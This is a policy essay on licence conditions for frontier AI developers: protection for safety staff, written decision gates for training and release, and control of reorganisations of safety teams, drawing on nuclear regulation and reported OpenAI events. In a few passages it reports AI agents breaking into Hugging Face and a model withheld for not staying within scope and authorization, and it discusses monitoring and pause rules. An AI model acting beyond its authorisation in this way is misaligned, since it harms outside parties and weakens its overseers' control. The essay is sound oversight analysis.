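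The three published a joint letter on 8 October, and each separately described the reasons they had heard. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him orally that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. In the opinion article *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026) and two fellow supporters of AI whistleblowers wrote that Balesni, who had been working on commitments between companies to keep AI reasoning open to monitoring, was told he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. Wang said OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email, which the company had let her access for recruiting, and that it had not revoked that access when she asked.

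The letter also denied that the three had leaked concerns about monitoring OpenAI's Astra model to the press. They feared that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or restricting what outside auditors could see. Koch points out that two days before the firings, OpenAI's president had signed a White House accord in which companies agreed to work with an independent evaluator.

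OpenAI has not published its evidence, and the researchers have an interest in how people see their conduct, so an outsider cannot tell which account is right. A regulator might not have been able to tell either, and a useful licence clause has to work even when the true reason is in dispute.

The OCC's dismissal clause would not have covered Korbak, because it protects only the head of the risk function. He wrote that he learned of his dismissal in a meeting with OpenAI's head of safety. If the head of safety made the decision, more protection for that post would not have helped Korbak.

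A clause like Article 38, extended from the officer to the officer's staff, would cover Korbak's case and probably Balesni's, since by their own accounts both lost their jobs over work they considered part of their duties. It would not cover Wang's, because reading an executive's email was not a safety task. In all three cases, the company could cite its policy on sensitive information in its defence.

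California's SB 53 protects staff who work on critical safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with the power to act. It does not list outside evaluators such as METR as recipients. Current and former staff of frontier companies had asked for wider protection in their 2024 "Right to Warn" letter, reproduced in VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety*, including an anonymous route to the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. A licence could recognise certain evaluators and protect communication with them, provided it also stated what staff may share, because a developer has good reasons to control who sees its model weights and security flaws.

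The clause most likely to have made a difference sets a procedure for dismissing or demoting safety staff: "The licensee shall not dismiss or demote a member of its safety staff until it has given written reasons to that person and to the board risk committee, and the committee has heard the person and approved the decision. The licensee may withdraw access to its systems immediately. It shall send the reasons to the regulator within five working days."

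This would have covered all three researchers, whatever the real reasons for their dismissal. OpenAI could still have taken Korbak's badge the same afternoon, as a company must be able to do when it suspects a leak. But it would have had to give written reasons, and directors would have heard his answer before he lost his job. If the evidence of misconduct was strong, the committee would have approved the dismissals, and OpenAI's remaining safety staff would have had less reason to fear that the company had punished dissent.

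The procedure would be a burden if it applied to every weak performer in a safety department of several hundred people. The licence could limit it to staff who, in the past year, have raised a formal objection or dealt with the regulator or a recognised evaluator. Some employees would then file objections to protect themselves, but that seems tolerable because the clause guarantees them only a hearing.

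### Keeping safety staff close to the work

The main objection to this separation is that it makes safety staff less useful. Evaluators who work apart from the training team hear about a new method after the researchers have built the model around it. Researchers may treat them as police and tell them as little as possible. Talented people may avoid a department that only reviews other people's models, and the training team may decide that safety is now someone else's job.

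The example of the invented company partly supports the objection. The engineer noticed the short time limit because she worked beside the testers. A safety officer in another building, reading a table of passing scores, would probably have missed it.

Separating fewer people is part of the answer. Researchers who build safeguards can stay with the researchers who build models, since both are front line. Only the people who judge the results need a different chain of command. The OCC's standards also hold the front line accountable for its own risks, so a developer that copied them could not tell its training team to leave safety to the safety officer.

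The other part is to embed the evaluators in the training team. They attend its meetings and see results as they arrive, but the safety officer hires them, reviews their work, sets their pay and decides when to reassign them. The nuclear rule allows this sort of arrangement because it regulates the authority and freedom of quality-assurance staff but lets the company decide where they sit in the organisation.

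Embedding can also fail, because an evaluator who has shared a product team's deadlines for a year may come to want the launch as much as the team does. Partly for this reason, the US nuclear regulator limits how long the inspectors it stations at power plants can stay at one site. An AI licence could require the safety officer to move embedded evaluators to another team every 18 months or so, though this would lose some of the knowledge that embedding is meant to preserve.

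The separate reporting line can also exist only on paper, as it did for some of Boeing's engineers. The licence should therefore specify what the supervisor must do: "The safety officer or the officer's deputy shall conduct the performance review of every evaluator who works within a product or research team, and shall meet each of them at least once a fortnight without members of that team present." An inspector can check this by asking a few evaluators who wrote their last review.

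## Documenting who decides on training runs and model releases

A protected safety officer can object freely, but her objection only matters if the company has to pause for it. In the invented example, the engineer raised her concern four days before launch, when customers already had a date. If a licence requires approval only at release, it delays arguments about danger until the launch is hardest to stop.

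Even a very strict release rule also misses problems that arise before release, such as the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was not monitoring the unreleased model behind the agents because it had underestimated what that model could do.

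### Five gates

A decision gate is a point that a project cannot pass until a named person gives written approval. A frontier AI licence needs at least five decision gates.

| Gate | Who proposes | Who advises | Who decides | Who can veto | What must be on file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting a large training run | Head of training | Safety officer, head of security | Accountable executive | Board risk committee | Forecast of abilities, test plan, results that would stop the run |
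| Continuing past a capability finding | Head of training | Evaluators | Accountable executive | Safety officer, until the committee rules | Test report, comparison with the forecast |
| Internal deployment | The team that wants the model | Evaluators, head of security | Accountable executive | Board risk committee | Users, permissions, monitoring, means of switching it off |
| External release | Head of product | Safety officer | Accountable executive | Board risk committee | Safeguard tests, objections, any date promised to customers |
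| Restarting after an incident | Head of the team whose work stopped | Investigators from outside that team | Board risk committee | Regulator | Cause, repair, evidence that the repair works |

A written objection from the safety officer delays any of the first four until the committee rules. The committee needs to meet only over capability findings she objects to.

The first gate is useful mainly for its list of results that would stop the run. If the head of training writes this list before the company has spent anything, they will find it harder to dismiss a worrying score two months later, when the company has spent a billion dollars.

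A restart needs a different decider because the accountable executive answers for the work that went wrong, and would be clearing herself.

### Where the developers' procedures leave the last word

Developers' published policies have long specified when to stop, but they are less consistent about who makes that decision. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares three of these policies, found that they set conditions for halting development and deployment, while the companies intended to explore oversight by boards or third parties.

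Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the Safety Advisory Group bases its recommendation on two staff reports, one on a model's capabilities and one on its safeguards and remaining risk. The chief executive, or someone he designates, then makes "all final decisions", including whether to accept the remaining risk. He or his designate also appoints the group's members and chair, and can decide without the group, so it cannot "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions, and the board itself can reverse them. According to the campaign Not For Private Gain (2026), the terms of OpenAI's 2025 restructuring require its directors to consider only its mission when they make safety decisions.

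So one person both makes the decision and picks the advisers. Under the framework, OpenAI promises to document the group's reasoning, and any employee may ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European rules, adds a written justification for accepting a risk, including the foreseeable conditions that would invalidate it. A licence should require the same. Neither document requires the chief executive to record that he rejected the group's advice, which is probably what a regulator would most want to know.

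OpenAI's 2025 framework mainly covers model releases and does not require approval before an ordinary training run starts. It also covers some agents that OpenAI uses only internally, and it requires the company to halt development if a model reaches the Critical level, the higher of the framework's two danger thresholds.

OpenAI began to fill that gap on 28 September 2026 with *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. The training team would write an argument, backed by evidence, that the run is safe enough. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, someone from another team would then look for flaws in the argument and write a dissent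 report, to which the training team would have to respond. The research head or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist would each hold a veto. The executives in charge of the run would also answer for the safety argument in their performance reviews.

OpenAI's early guidelines set out the strongest decision procedure that any frontier developer has described in public, though OpenAI said it was still putting them into practice. If the vetoes in the guidelines bind the chief executive, he no longer makes the final decision on the runs they cover. But the Preparedness Framework still gives him all final decisions. OpenAI has not explained which document prevails, so a licence would have to specify this.

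Under Anthropic's 2024 policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided together on training and release, so a licence that copied it would need to say what happens if they disagree. In February 2026 Anthropic rolled back its commitment to pause training if a model's capabilities outran the company's ability to control them, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). This leaves more to the judgement of whoever decides.

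Google DeepMind refers to an "appropriate governance function", so an outsider cannot tell whether the laboratory's chief executive, a council or someone at Alphabet makes the final decision.

### OpenAI's decisions on Astra

Between August and late September 2026, OpenAI took one family of models, Astra, through most of the gates in the table and published more about the process than developers usually do.

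On 7 August OpenAI announced that it had concluded the previous night that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in its model Astra. A model at that level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company was pausing internal Astra work that did not meet its new security controls. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of the delay.

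Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned run of that kind remained on hold until OpenAI restarted it on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) designated Astra as Critical, the first model to receive that label, and judged its safeguards good enough for release.

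None of the three posts names anyone who took these decisions. They are written in the first person plural and mention neither the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation nor a review by the board's committee. Executives did talk to journalists. Mia Glaese, a safety lead at OpenAI, said in an interview quoted by Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark*, that the company was "very far from everything running back to normal". Her explanation of the slowdown does not show who ordered it or who could have refused.

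OpenAI's framework requires it to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI restarted the large run four days before it announced the designation. It may have already reached its conclusion and specified the safeguards, or it may have restarted while still unsure. Either might be defensible, but nobody outside the company can check which happened without a record of the decision. OpenAI also continued smaller-scale training throughout, so a drafter who uses the word "halt" should define what has to stop.

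*OpenAI has already ended an internal pause*, a post on the Alignment Forum, criticises the arrangement as circular. The halt lasts until OpenAI specifies safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, and OpenAI writes that standard. The post argues that OpenAI could follow its process perfectly and still leave the public uninformed, because it has never published the standard. It calls for developers to publish their criteria before they make the determination.

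A licence could partly achieve this without full publication: "When the licensee stops work on a covered model for safety reasons, it shall within five working days file with the regulator the conditions for restarting. It may amend them later, giving reasons." The licensee needs the right to amend because an investigation may show that the first diagnosis was wrong. But the regulator would have a record of each change and could see if a company kept lowering its conditions.

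In late September OpenAI decided not to release a later version, GPT-6.1 Astra. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* and Parks (2026), *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*, reported the decision. OpenAI said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization". This was a judgement about the model's behaviour, so a record form limited to dangerous capabilities would have had no place for it. Accounts also differed on what OpenAI had stopped. 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, described a pause in training the latest models, while the American reports described a withheld release. A one-line public notice stating whether the decision applied to training or release would have cleared this up.

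The decision does show that OpenAI's release gate can stop a release, whoever operates it. Models that companies never release may be the harder test. In late November, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released, and that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. If companies do keep such models in-house, the internal deployment gate will be the last one the models pass, and a licence that sets lighter requirements for it than for the release gate will focus on the wrong gate.

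### A one-page record for an invented run

Suppose the invented company now has a licence and plans a training run of 3 × 10^27 operations, 30 times the Senate framework's threshold. On 400,000 chips, each performing 10^15 useful operations a second, the run takes about 87 days.

In the record for the first gate, the company committed itself to testing a saved copy of the model 40% of the way through, on about day 35. Evaluators would give the model 20 network-intrusion tasks with a time limit of one hour each. If it completed more than five, they would repeat the test with a 24-hour limit before the run continued. The model completes seven. The page that the company then files might look like this, with job titles standing in for names:

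| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Run and gate | 3 × 10^27 operations; continuing past a capability finding |
| Decision due | Day 35, at 1.2 × 10^27 operations |
| Proposal | Head of training: continue to the end |
| Finding | 7 of 20 tasks within one hour; forecast was 2, trigger was more than 5 |
| Missing evidence | 24-hour test, due on day 38; evaluators received their chips three days late |
| Advice | Safety officer: wait for the 24-hour test |
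| Main objection, in the objector's words | Evaluator: "A short time limit hid most of what the last model could do." |
| Outside pressure | Customers expect a release on day 130 |
| Decision | Accountable executive: pause the run, day 35, 16:10 |
| Conditions for continuing | 12 tasks or fewer in the 24-hour test; above 12, isolate the model further and retest |
| Expiry | Day 42; if unresolved, the board risk committee decides |
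| Signed | Accountable executive, safety officer |

A later reader can see on the page both the forecast beside the result and the reason the evidence was late. These could be hard to find in a longer document.

### When the evidence is late

Suppose the head of research, the chief scientist and the safety officer review the run, as in OpenAI's September guidelines. The first two want to continue. The safety officer wants the missing result but has no proof that the model is dangerous.

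| Rule | What happens on day 35 |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | The run continues by two votes to one |
| Single veto | The run continues unless the safety officer vetoes it without the result |
| Default to stop | The run pauses, and nobody has to object |

Three more days of training amount to about 10^26 operations, the minimum the Senate framework would require to cover a model. Under a majority vote, the company adds that much training to a model it has not finished testing.

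A single officer's veto is strong when the test results are in. On day 35, though, she would have to stop a run worth well over a billion dollars because a result is still missing. Some officers would do it. Others would reason that three days hardly matter and let the run continue, and after a few such decisions everyone would learn that a late test would not stop a run.

Under a default to stop, the person who wants to continue needs the evidence. This gives the head of training a reason, weeks earlier, to see that the evaluators get their chips on time, because a delay would set his schedule back by several days. Under a majority vote, he loses nothing if they get their chips late.

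The rule can put evaluators under pressure to finish quickly. The test plan from the first gate gives them some protection, because a shortened test would not meet it. Someone who wanted to block a run could also drag out a test, so the sample record expires after a week and passes to the committee.

OpenAI already uses the same principle over much shorter periods. When its monitoring raises a highest-priority alert, the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot. The September guidelines would require an automatic pause if nobody acknowledged an urgent alert in time, 卜 reports. Under that rule, an engineer could acknowledge the alert and let the run continue, whereas the August rule requires someone to reach a conclusion.

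OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, sets out safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment. The research systems can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). At that speed, most of the delay in an emergency comes from finding someone authorised to give the instruction. The licence should therefore let the engineers on duty stop a run on their own authority, and reserve the gates for restarting it.

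A clause for all five gates could read: "The licensee shall not pass a gate without a signed record that names the decision-maker and lists the evidence and every objection. If evidence the test plan requires is missing on the decision date, the work shall not begin or, if under way, shall pause."

### What the delay costs

If the invented company rents its chips at $2 an hour each, the cluster costs about $19 million a day, and the three-day pause costs up to $58 million, or roughly 3.5% of the run's cost. The pause would cost less if the company could use the chips for other work in the meantime. That is a lot to pay for a test that may be reassuring, though it is a small share of the total.

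The real cases suggest that safeguards can be a greater burden than waiting. OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had brought great cost and delays to its frontier research, and it estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models. Gates add to this burden mostly when they reveal a problem. The paperwork is small by comparison. A developer that releases a major model about every 110 days, the interval Gomez and colleagues give, would file about 13 ordinary records a year if every model passed the first four gates once.

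Competition from rivals is the more serious concern. Axios quotes Anthropic's argument for dropping its pause commitment, which starts from what happens if one developer pauses alone. A licence partly addresses this, because every licensee would have to stop on the same terms. But it would not cover developers in countries that don't require one, and a company that loses two weeks to a foreign competitor has a fair complaint.

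OpenAI's framework allows it to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, provided that the change does not meaningfully increase overall risk, that OpenAI acknowledges it publicly and that OpenAI remains more protective than the other developer. A licence could permit something similar, but the decision record should then name the rival model and attach the evidence. Otherwise, companies could routinely justify such changes with unsupported claims about their competitors.

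### Records written for lawyers

Everyone who signs a decision record knows that a court may read it after a disaster, so the safest record for them is a bland one that describes a thorough process and careful weighing of considerations, and never mentions that anybody was worried. The company's lawyers might draft every page. They might also route the records through the legal department so that the company can claim legal privilege, the right to keep communications with lawyers confidential, and the regulator would then see none of them.

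The form of the record can limit how much lawyers soften it. They can soften a paragraph of reasoning, but have little room to soften an entry such as "forecast 2, result 7". Objectors should write their own objections, and the licence should forbid anyone to edit them. Lawyers still have a proper role, since they may spot that a release would breach the licence, and they can put their advice on a separate page.

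A separate clause needs to cover legal privilege. American banks can already give privileged documents to their supervisors without losing the privilege against anyone else, and Congress could give AI developers the same protection.

The more difficult choice is whether to keep the records out of private lawsuits altogether. Staff would write more candidly if victims' lawyers could not quote them, but people harmed by a model would lose the best evidence of what the company knew. A narrower rule seems better. It would protect evaluators from personal liability for anything they write in an honest objection, but the company could still be held liable for ignoring it.

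## Controlling changes to the safety organisation

A company could satisfy every condition described so far on the day it receives its licence and undo the arrangements a month later. Suppose the invented company appoints an independent safety officer, gives her a team of testers and passes its first inspection. It then moves the testers into the product department. The officer keeps her protected post, but she no longer has staff who can tell her that a test was too short. The rule against product executives supervising her staff doesn't prevent this, because the testers are no longer her staff.

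A licence can require organisational change control, under which a company must assess any reorganisation that affects safety, and notify the regulator or get its approval, before making the change. OpenAI's 2025 agreements with two attorneys general require some notice, but no law yet requires a frontier developer to get permission before closing a safety team.

### OpenAI's safety teams since 2023

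At the end of 2023 OpenAI had three safety teams, according to techyes' *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023), a copy of an item in The Verge. Safety Systems worked on releasing models safely, Preparedness assessed the risks of new models, and Superalignment researched how to control AI more intelligent than people. They replaced an older trust and safety division whose head had left that July.

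In July 2023, OpenAI announced Superalignment, a team to which it promised a share of its computing power. It dissolved the team in May 2024 after the two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. The company told Bloomberg that it was integrating the group more deeply into its other research. The AGI Readiness team, which advised on whether OpenAI and the world were prepared for AI as capable as people, ended in October 2024. Its head, Miles Brundage, announced that he was leaving and that his staff would join other teams.

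OpenAI closed its Mission Alignment team in February 2026. *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (Ropek, 2026) reported that the company confirmed it had given the members other roles, and that it made their leader "chief futurist". OpenAI had described the team's purpose as making its systems safe and trustworthy, but the team also explained the company's mission to staff and the public, so it is doubtful whether it counts as a safety team.

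The status of the Preparedness team is less clear, because OpenAI denies closing it. The team has had at least three heads. Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman* that Aleksander Mądry, who set up the team, moved to another research role the following year. The newsletter Obsolete reported that his successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, had left the post weeks before he mentioned it on LinkedIn. Dylan Scandinaro arrived from Anthropic in February 2026 and held the job for about five months.

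In July 2026 OpenAI's head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, also left, and the company merged safety with research under a new vice-president (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*). The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of that month and given biological and cyber risk to senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI called this streamlining before its stock market listing (The Next Web, 2026, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*).

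OpenAI replied that Preparedness still existed and that its research leaders for each kind of risk reported to Saachi Jain, the new head of safety. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) carried an apology for the original story and described Scandinaro's move as the only change to the team. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report by 18 August.

*OpenAI Report Card*, a critics' page, counts four dissolved teams, including Preparedness, which it says ended just before the Hugging Face break-in. Press reports say Preparedness ended after the break-in, and whether it ended at all is disputed. OpenAI clearly closed two safety teams, Superalignment and AGI Readiness, and a third if Mission Alignment counts.

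When a company breaks up its central risk team, no single team sees all the risks together. There is still a reasonable case for doing so. The Next Web argues that a central team can become a place where warnings are filed and forgotten. In the case of OpenAI's Preparedness team, outsiders cannot establish what changed, because the company never had to file a description of who did the work before and after.

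Other companies have broken up similar teams, though these worked more on the ethics of AI products than on catastrophic risk. Meta dissolved its Responsible AI team in November 2023 and moved most of the members to generative AI products. Earlier that year, Microsoft laid off a team that advised product designers on ethics but kept its central Office of Responsible AI. Reporters watch OpenAI more closely than its rivals, so the shorter record elsewhere may only reflect less press coverage.

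### What a British nuclear licence requires

The strongest existing rule on reorganisation is Condition 36 of Britain's nuclear site licences. Breaking any of the 36 standard conditions that the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) attaches to these licences is a criminal offence. ONR's predecessor, the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, added Condition 36 to every site licence in August 1999, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, after a decade in which operators had cut staff and handed work to contractors. The Independent's *Chronic safety faults at Dounreay* reported inspectors' finding that reorganisation at the Scottish site had "so weakened the management and technical base" that the operator was poorly placed to do its main job.

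Condition 36 requires the operator to keep enough money and staff to run the site safely, and to control any change to its structure or resources that may affect safety. The operator must grade each change by its importance to safety and justify it in writing. The regulator can order the operator to halt a change, and the operator then needs the regulator's consent to resume it.

ONR's *Organisational change* (2024), a guide for inspectors, describes how the process should work:

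1. The operator writes a baseline, which lists the posts, skills and staff numbers it needs to manage nuclear safety. Inspectors check that the operator has justified these numbers and has not simply written down its existing structure.
2. A manager who wants to change something compares the proposal with the baseline and gives it a grade from 1 to 4, according to the harm it could do if the company planned or carried it out badly. The grade ignores any precautions, so the manager can't lower it by promising extra training.
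3. For a serious change, the operator assesses the risks and lists what must be in place first. It also picks early warning signs to watch, such as overtime or a maintenance backlog.
4. A grade 1 change waits for ONR's formal agreement. The operator must send ONR a grade 2 change at least 20 working days ahead, and ONR can decide to review it before it proceeds. Grades 3 and 4 go into a register that inspectors sample.
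5. Afterwards the operator checks whether the change worked and updates the baseline.

A merger or the large-scale outsourcing of a safety function would be grade 1, and a significant cut to a safety team would be grade 2. ONR warns inspectors about "salami slicing", in which an operator splits a big change into small ones that each earn a low grade. It also considers it risky to demote the head of safety from the board or executive team. Replacing one person with an equally qualified one does not normally count as an organisational change.

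ONR's power to agree or refuse a grade 1 change comes from the operator's own procedures, and ONR concedes that such "derived" powers have no formal legal basis. Its firm legal power is to order a halt to a change. An AI licence should itself give the regulator the power to approve or refuse such changes.

Condition 13 also requires a nuclear safety committee. Under ONR's *Licence condition handbook* (2017), the operator must appoint at least seven members, including at least one who is independent of its operations. At least five members must attend each meeting, including an independent one. ONR approves the terms of reference, can reject a member and receives the minutes within 14 days. The committee only advises, but an operator that intends to reject its advice must tell ONR and give reasons. Major reorganisations normally go to this committee before the regulator.

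ONR has to approve even modest changes to the committee. When the uranium enrichment company Urenco rewrote its committee's terms of reference and its procedure for urgent proposals, ONR (2021) assessed both and recommended approval.

### When the regulator stepped in

The clearest intervention came just before Condition 36 was introduced. British Energy owned two companies that together ran eight nuclear power stations. It had cut just over 1,000 jobs since its privatisation in 1996, according to Hansard (2000), the record of Parliament. In 1998 it proposed to merge the two companies' technical teams from January 1999. The inspectorate let the boards and some functions unrelated to safety merge, but withheld agreement on the rest until it had audited both companies. A copy of the audit survives because NIRS (2000), an American anti-nuclear group, filed it with the US nuclear regulator.

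Inspectors interviewed more than 250 people at the two companies and their contractors. They found that managers had set conditions for letting staff go and then loosened them, so that a duty to provide a trained replacement became a duty to "provide training". Some managers had signed the justification for letting someone go after that person had left. One company had never formally worked out the minimum skills it needed, and it relied on a single expert in each of several specialist fields.

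The inspectorate required the companies to stop cutting jobs until they could show that their forecasts of future work were reliable and their procedures would protect safety. It did not think the stations were in immediate danger. British Energy had objected that the draft ignored the company's existing measures, as Nuclear Engineering International reported. The final version made 103 recommendations, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *The strategy of closure*.

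Under Condition 36, ONR's recent interventions have been milder. At Sellafield, Britain's largest nuclear site, ONR (2023) gave an Amber rating, meaning it wanted improvement, because the operator had too few reliability engineers and only a "rudimentary observance" of its own procedures. ONR's *Sellafield inspection ID 54109* (2025) records another Amber and an enforcement letter, because the company could not show that it understood or controlled operations in one building. ONR's *Sellafield site inspection ID 54046* (2026) records a third Amber, for immature staff planning in the waste retrieval programme.

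These cases concern staff shortages more than reorganisations. ONR expects to use its halt order rarely. The condition has given inspectors a reason to keep asking about staff numbers, but three Amber ratings in under three years suggest that it has not ensured Sellafield is properly staffed.

### The American rule on quality-assurance programmes

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission controls a narrower set of changes. Under 10 CFR 50.54(a), a plant owner may change its approved quality-assurance programme without prior approval if the change does not reduce the commitments the commission accepted. A change that does reduce them needs approval first, but the owner may treat it as accepted if the commission does not reply within 60 days.

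The rule lists some changes that do not count as reductions. An owner can replace specific job titles with generic ones that make the function clear. It can also reorganise, as long as the quality staff keep enough authority and independence from cost and schedule.

Frontier developers constantly rename and rearrange teams, so a test of whether a change reduces their commitments suits them better than a test of whether it "may affect safety". Approval by default after 60 days suits them less, because a new AI regulator with a handful of staff could approve the closure of a testing team by failing to review the request in time.

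### A condition for frontier developers

A licence could combine the grades used in the British system with the American test. Its core clause might read: "The licensee shall keep a baseline, approved by the regulator, that lists each safety function, the staff, skills and computing power it needs, and the officer to whom it reports. The licensee shall not reduce a listed function, whatever the cause and whichever team performs it, except as this condition allows."

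The baseline lists functions rather than team names because names go out of date quickly. A licence written in December 2023 that required OpenAI to maintain "Superalignment" would have been out of date within six months, and the company could have complied by keeping the team's name while moving its staff elsewhere. A requirement to maintain "testing models for dangerous capabilities" would still make sense now. The words "whatever the cause" cover resignations. The company can't stop people leaving, but it can tell the regulator that a function has shrunk and restaff it.

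| Grade | Changes | What the licensee must do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ending a function; putting it under an executive who trains or sells models; removing a third or more of its staff or computing power within 12 months; merging with or selling to another company | Wait for the regulator's written agreement |
| 2 | Removing between a tenth and a third within 12 months; leaving the head's post empty for more than 30 days | Give 20 working days' notice, and wait if the regulator calls the change in |
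| 3 | Smaller reductions; moving staff from one safety function to another | Enter the change in a register beforehand |
| 4 | Renaming teams; moving desks; replacing someone with an equally qualified person; adding staff | Update the baseline |

The licensee can't make resignations wait for approval, so it would report them within five working days and file a plan to replace the staff.

Under this table, OpenAI's merger of safety and research in July 2026 would have been grade 1 if the new vice-president was also responsible for training models. If Engadget's account is correct, the changes to Preparedness would have been grade 4, provided that somebody equally qualified replaced Scandinaro. If the Financial Times's account is correct, they could have been grade 1. OpenAI would have had to file a baseline showing which account was correct.

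Emergencies need an exception, because a developer that discovers a break-in may want to move twenty evaluators to the investigation the same day. Under Condition 13, urgent proposals follow a procedure that the committee and ONR approve in advance. An AI licence could use a simpler rule: "In an emergency the licensee may move staff between safety functions for up to 30 days, and shall inform the regulator within 24 hours. It shall not start a large training run or release a covered model while any listed function is below its baseline." The second sentence would keep a company from declaring an emergency in order to launch with fewer testers.

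### Moving 70 of 120 safety staff

Suppose the invented company has grown and now employs 120 safety staff in four functions, all under the safety officer. It wants to move 70 of them into product teams, where they would report to product managers.

| Function | Staff now | To move | Left | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | 40 | 30 | 10 | 75% |
| Attacking the model's safeguards | 35 | 25 | 10 | 71% |
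| Monitoring internal use | 25 | 10 | 15 | 40% |
| Reviewing evidence before decisions | 20 | 5 | 15 | 25% |
| Total | 120 | 70 | 50 | 58% |

The first three functions lose more than a third of their staff, so the proposal is grade 1. The regulator would also want to know what the remaining staff could do, because the percentages alone do not show whether the proposal is dangerous. Suppose a full round of dangerous-capability tests takes 180 person-weeks. Forty testers would finish it in four and a half weeks, but ten would need 18 weeks, or 126 days. With major releases about 110 days apart, the next model would arrive before the ten testers had finished testing the last one.

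The company might answer that the 30 testers will go on testing in their new teams. It could then leave them under the safety officer and move only their desks, a grade 4 change that needs no permission. That would be enough if the company mainly wants its testers close to the engineers. If it still insists on the new reporting line, the regulator has good reason to ask why.

The company might then decide that ten of the 35 people who attack safeguards really spend their time building them, and should belong to the product side. Moving them would cut one function by 29%, which is a grade 2 change. The ten could move after 20 working days if no one objected.

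The company might also try to move its capability testers ten at a time. Moving the first ten removes a quarter of the function, which is a grade 2 change. Moving the second ten brings the loss over 12 months to half, which is a grade 1 change, so the company has to stop and ask for permission.

### Objections to controlling reorganisations

Research organisations reorganise often, sometimes for good reasons, such as a project ending or a new danger that needs people quickly. Even at British Energy, some staff told the auditors that downsizing had improved co-ordination and focus. Four weeks' notice is also a long time for a company that releases several major models a year. The condition limits the burden by exempting changes that strengthen a function or merely move it. ONR similarly accepts looser procedures from companies still building their first plant. Developers could also write the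 detailed guidance themselves, as British operators did in the Safety Directors Forum's *Nuclear Baseline and the Management of Organisational Change* (2025). ONR treats consistency with that guidance as sufficient for compliance.

The evidence is better for the complaint that regulators judge organisations badly. Inspectors examined British Energy's procedures in 1997 and early 1998 and found them generally acceptable, but in 1999 the auditors found flaws in both the procedures and their use. According to ONR's *Dounreay* (2024), its inspectors decided that a six-week-old reorganisation at the site was too new to rate and recommended quarterly meetings instead. That was probably sensible, but it means a regulator may not know whether a change was safe until long after agreeing to it.

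A regulator applying the sample condition would have an easier job, because it would only have to judge whether 10 people can do work that the company itself said needed 40, not which structure is best. It would still have to talk to those 10 people, since ONR's *LC 36*, a more recent guide for inspectors, warns that filling posts is not enough if the people in them can't realistically do the work.

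The condition could also discourage companies from setting up safety teams. If OpenAI had known in 2023 that it would need permission to close Superalignment, it might never have announced the team. The baseline should therefore record the minimum that a function needs for its workload. If the company in the example needs only 90 people for its tests and reviews, it can move the other 30 freely. The percentages in the grades should then apply to the 90. This gives the company a reason to argue for a low baseline, so the regulator has to approve the baseline.

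Long-term research would remain mostly unprotected, because no release this year depends on it. A regulator can compare the number of testers with the number of tests, but it has no similar way to judge how many researchers an unsolved problem needs. If a government wants developers to keep funding such research, a separate condition that sets aside a fixed share of spending or computing power for it would be easier to enforce.

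## Telling a working structure from a paper one

An inspector has to look for decisions that came out differently because the company's governance structure existed. If she only compared the structure with the licence, she would miss one that met the licence's terms but had no effect on the company's decisions.

### Why companies adopt structures that change nothing

The best-developed explanation comes from research on American employment law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work without clearly defining it, so employers had to decide what it meant and how to measure their own compliance. Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law* summarises a 1992 article that the sociologist Lauren Edelman built on this observation. Employers adopted grievance procedures, formal evaluations and anti-harassment policies. *The Sorry State of Civil Rights*, Dobbin's review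 of a later book by Edelman, describes a large number of consultants, lawyers and human resources staff who helped to develop and justify such measures, many of them "symbolic".

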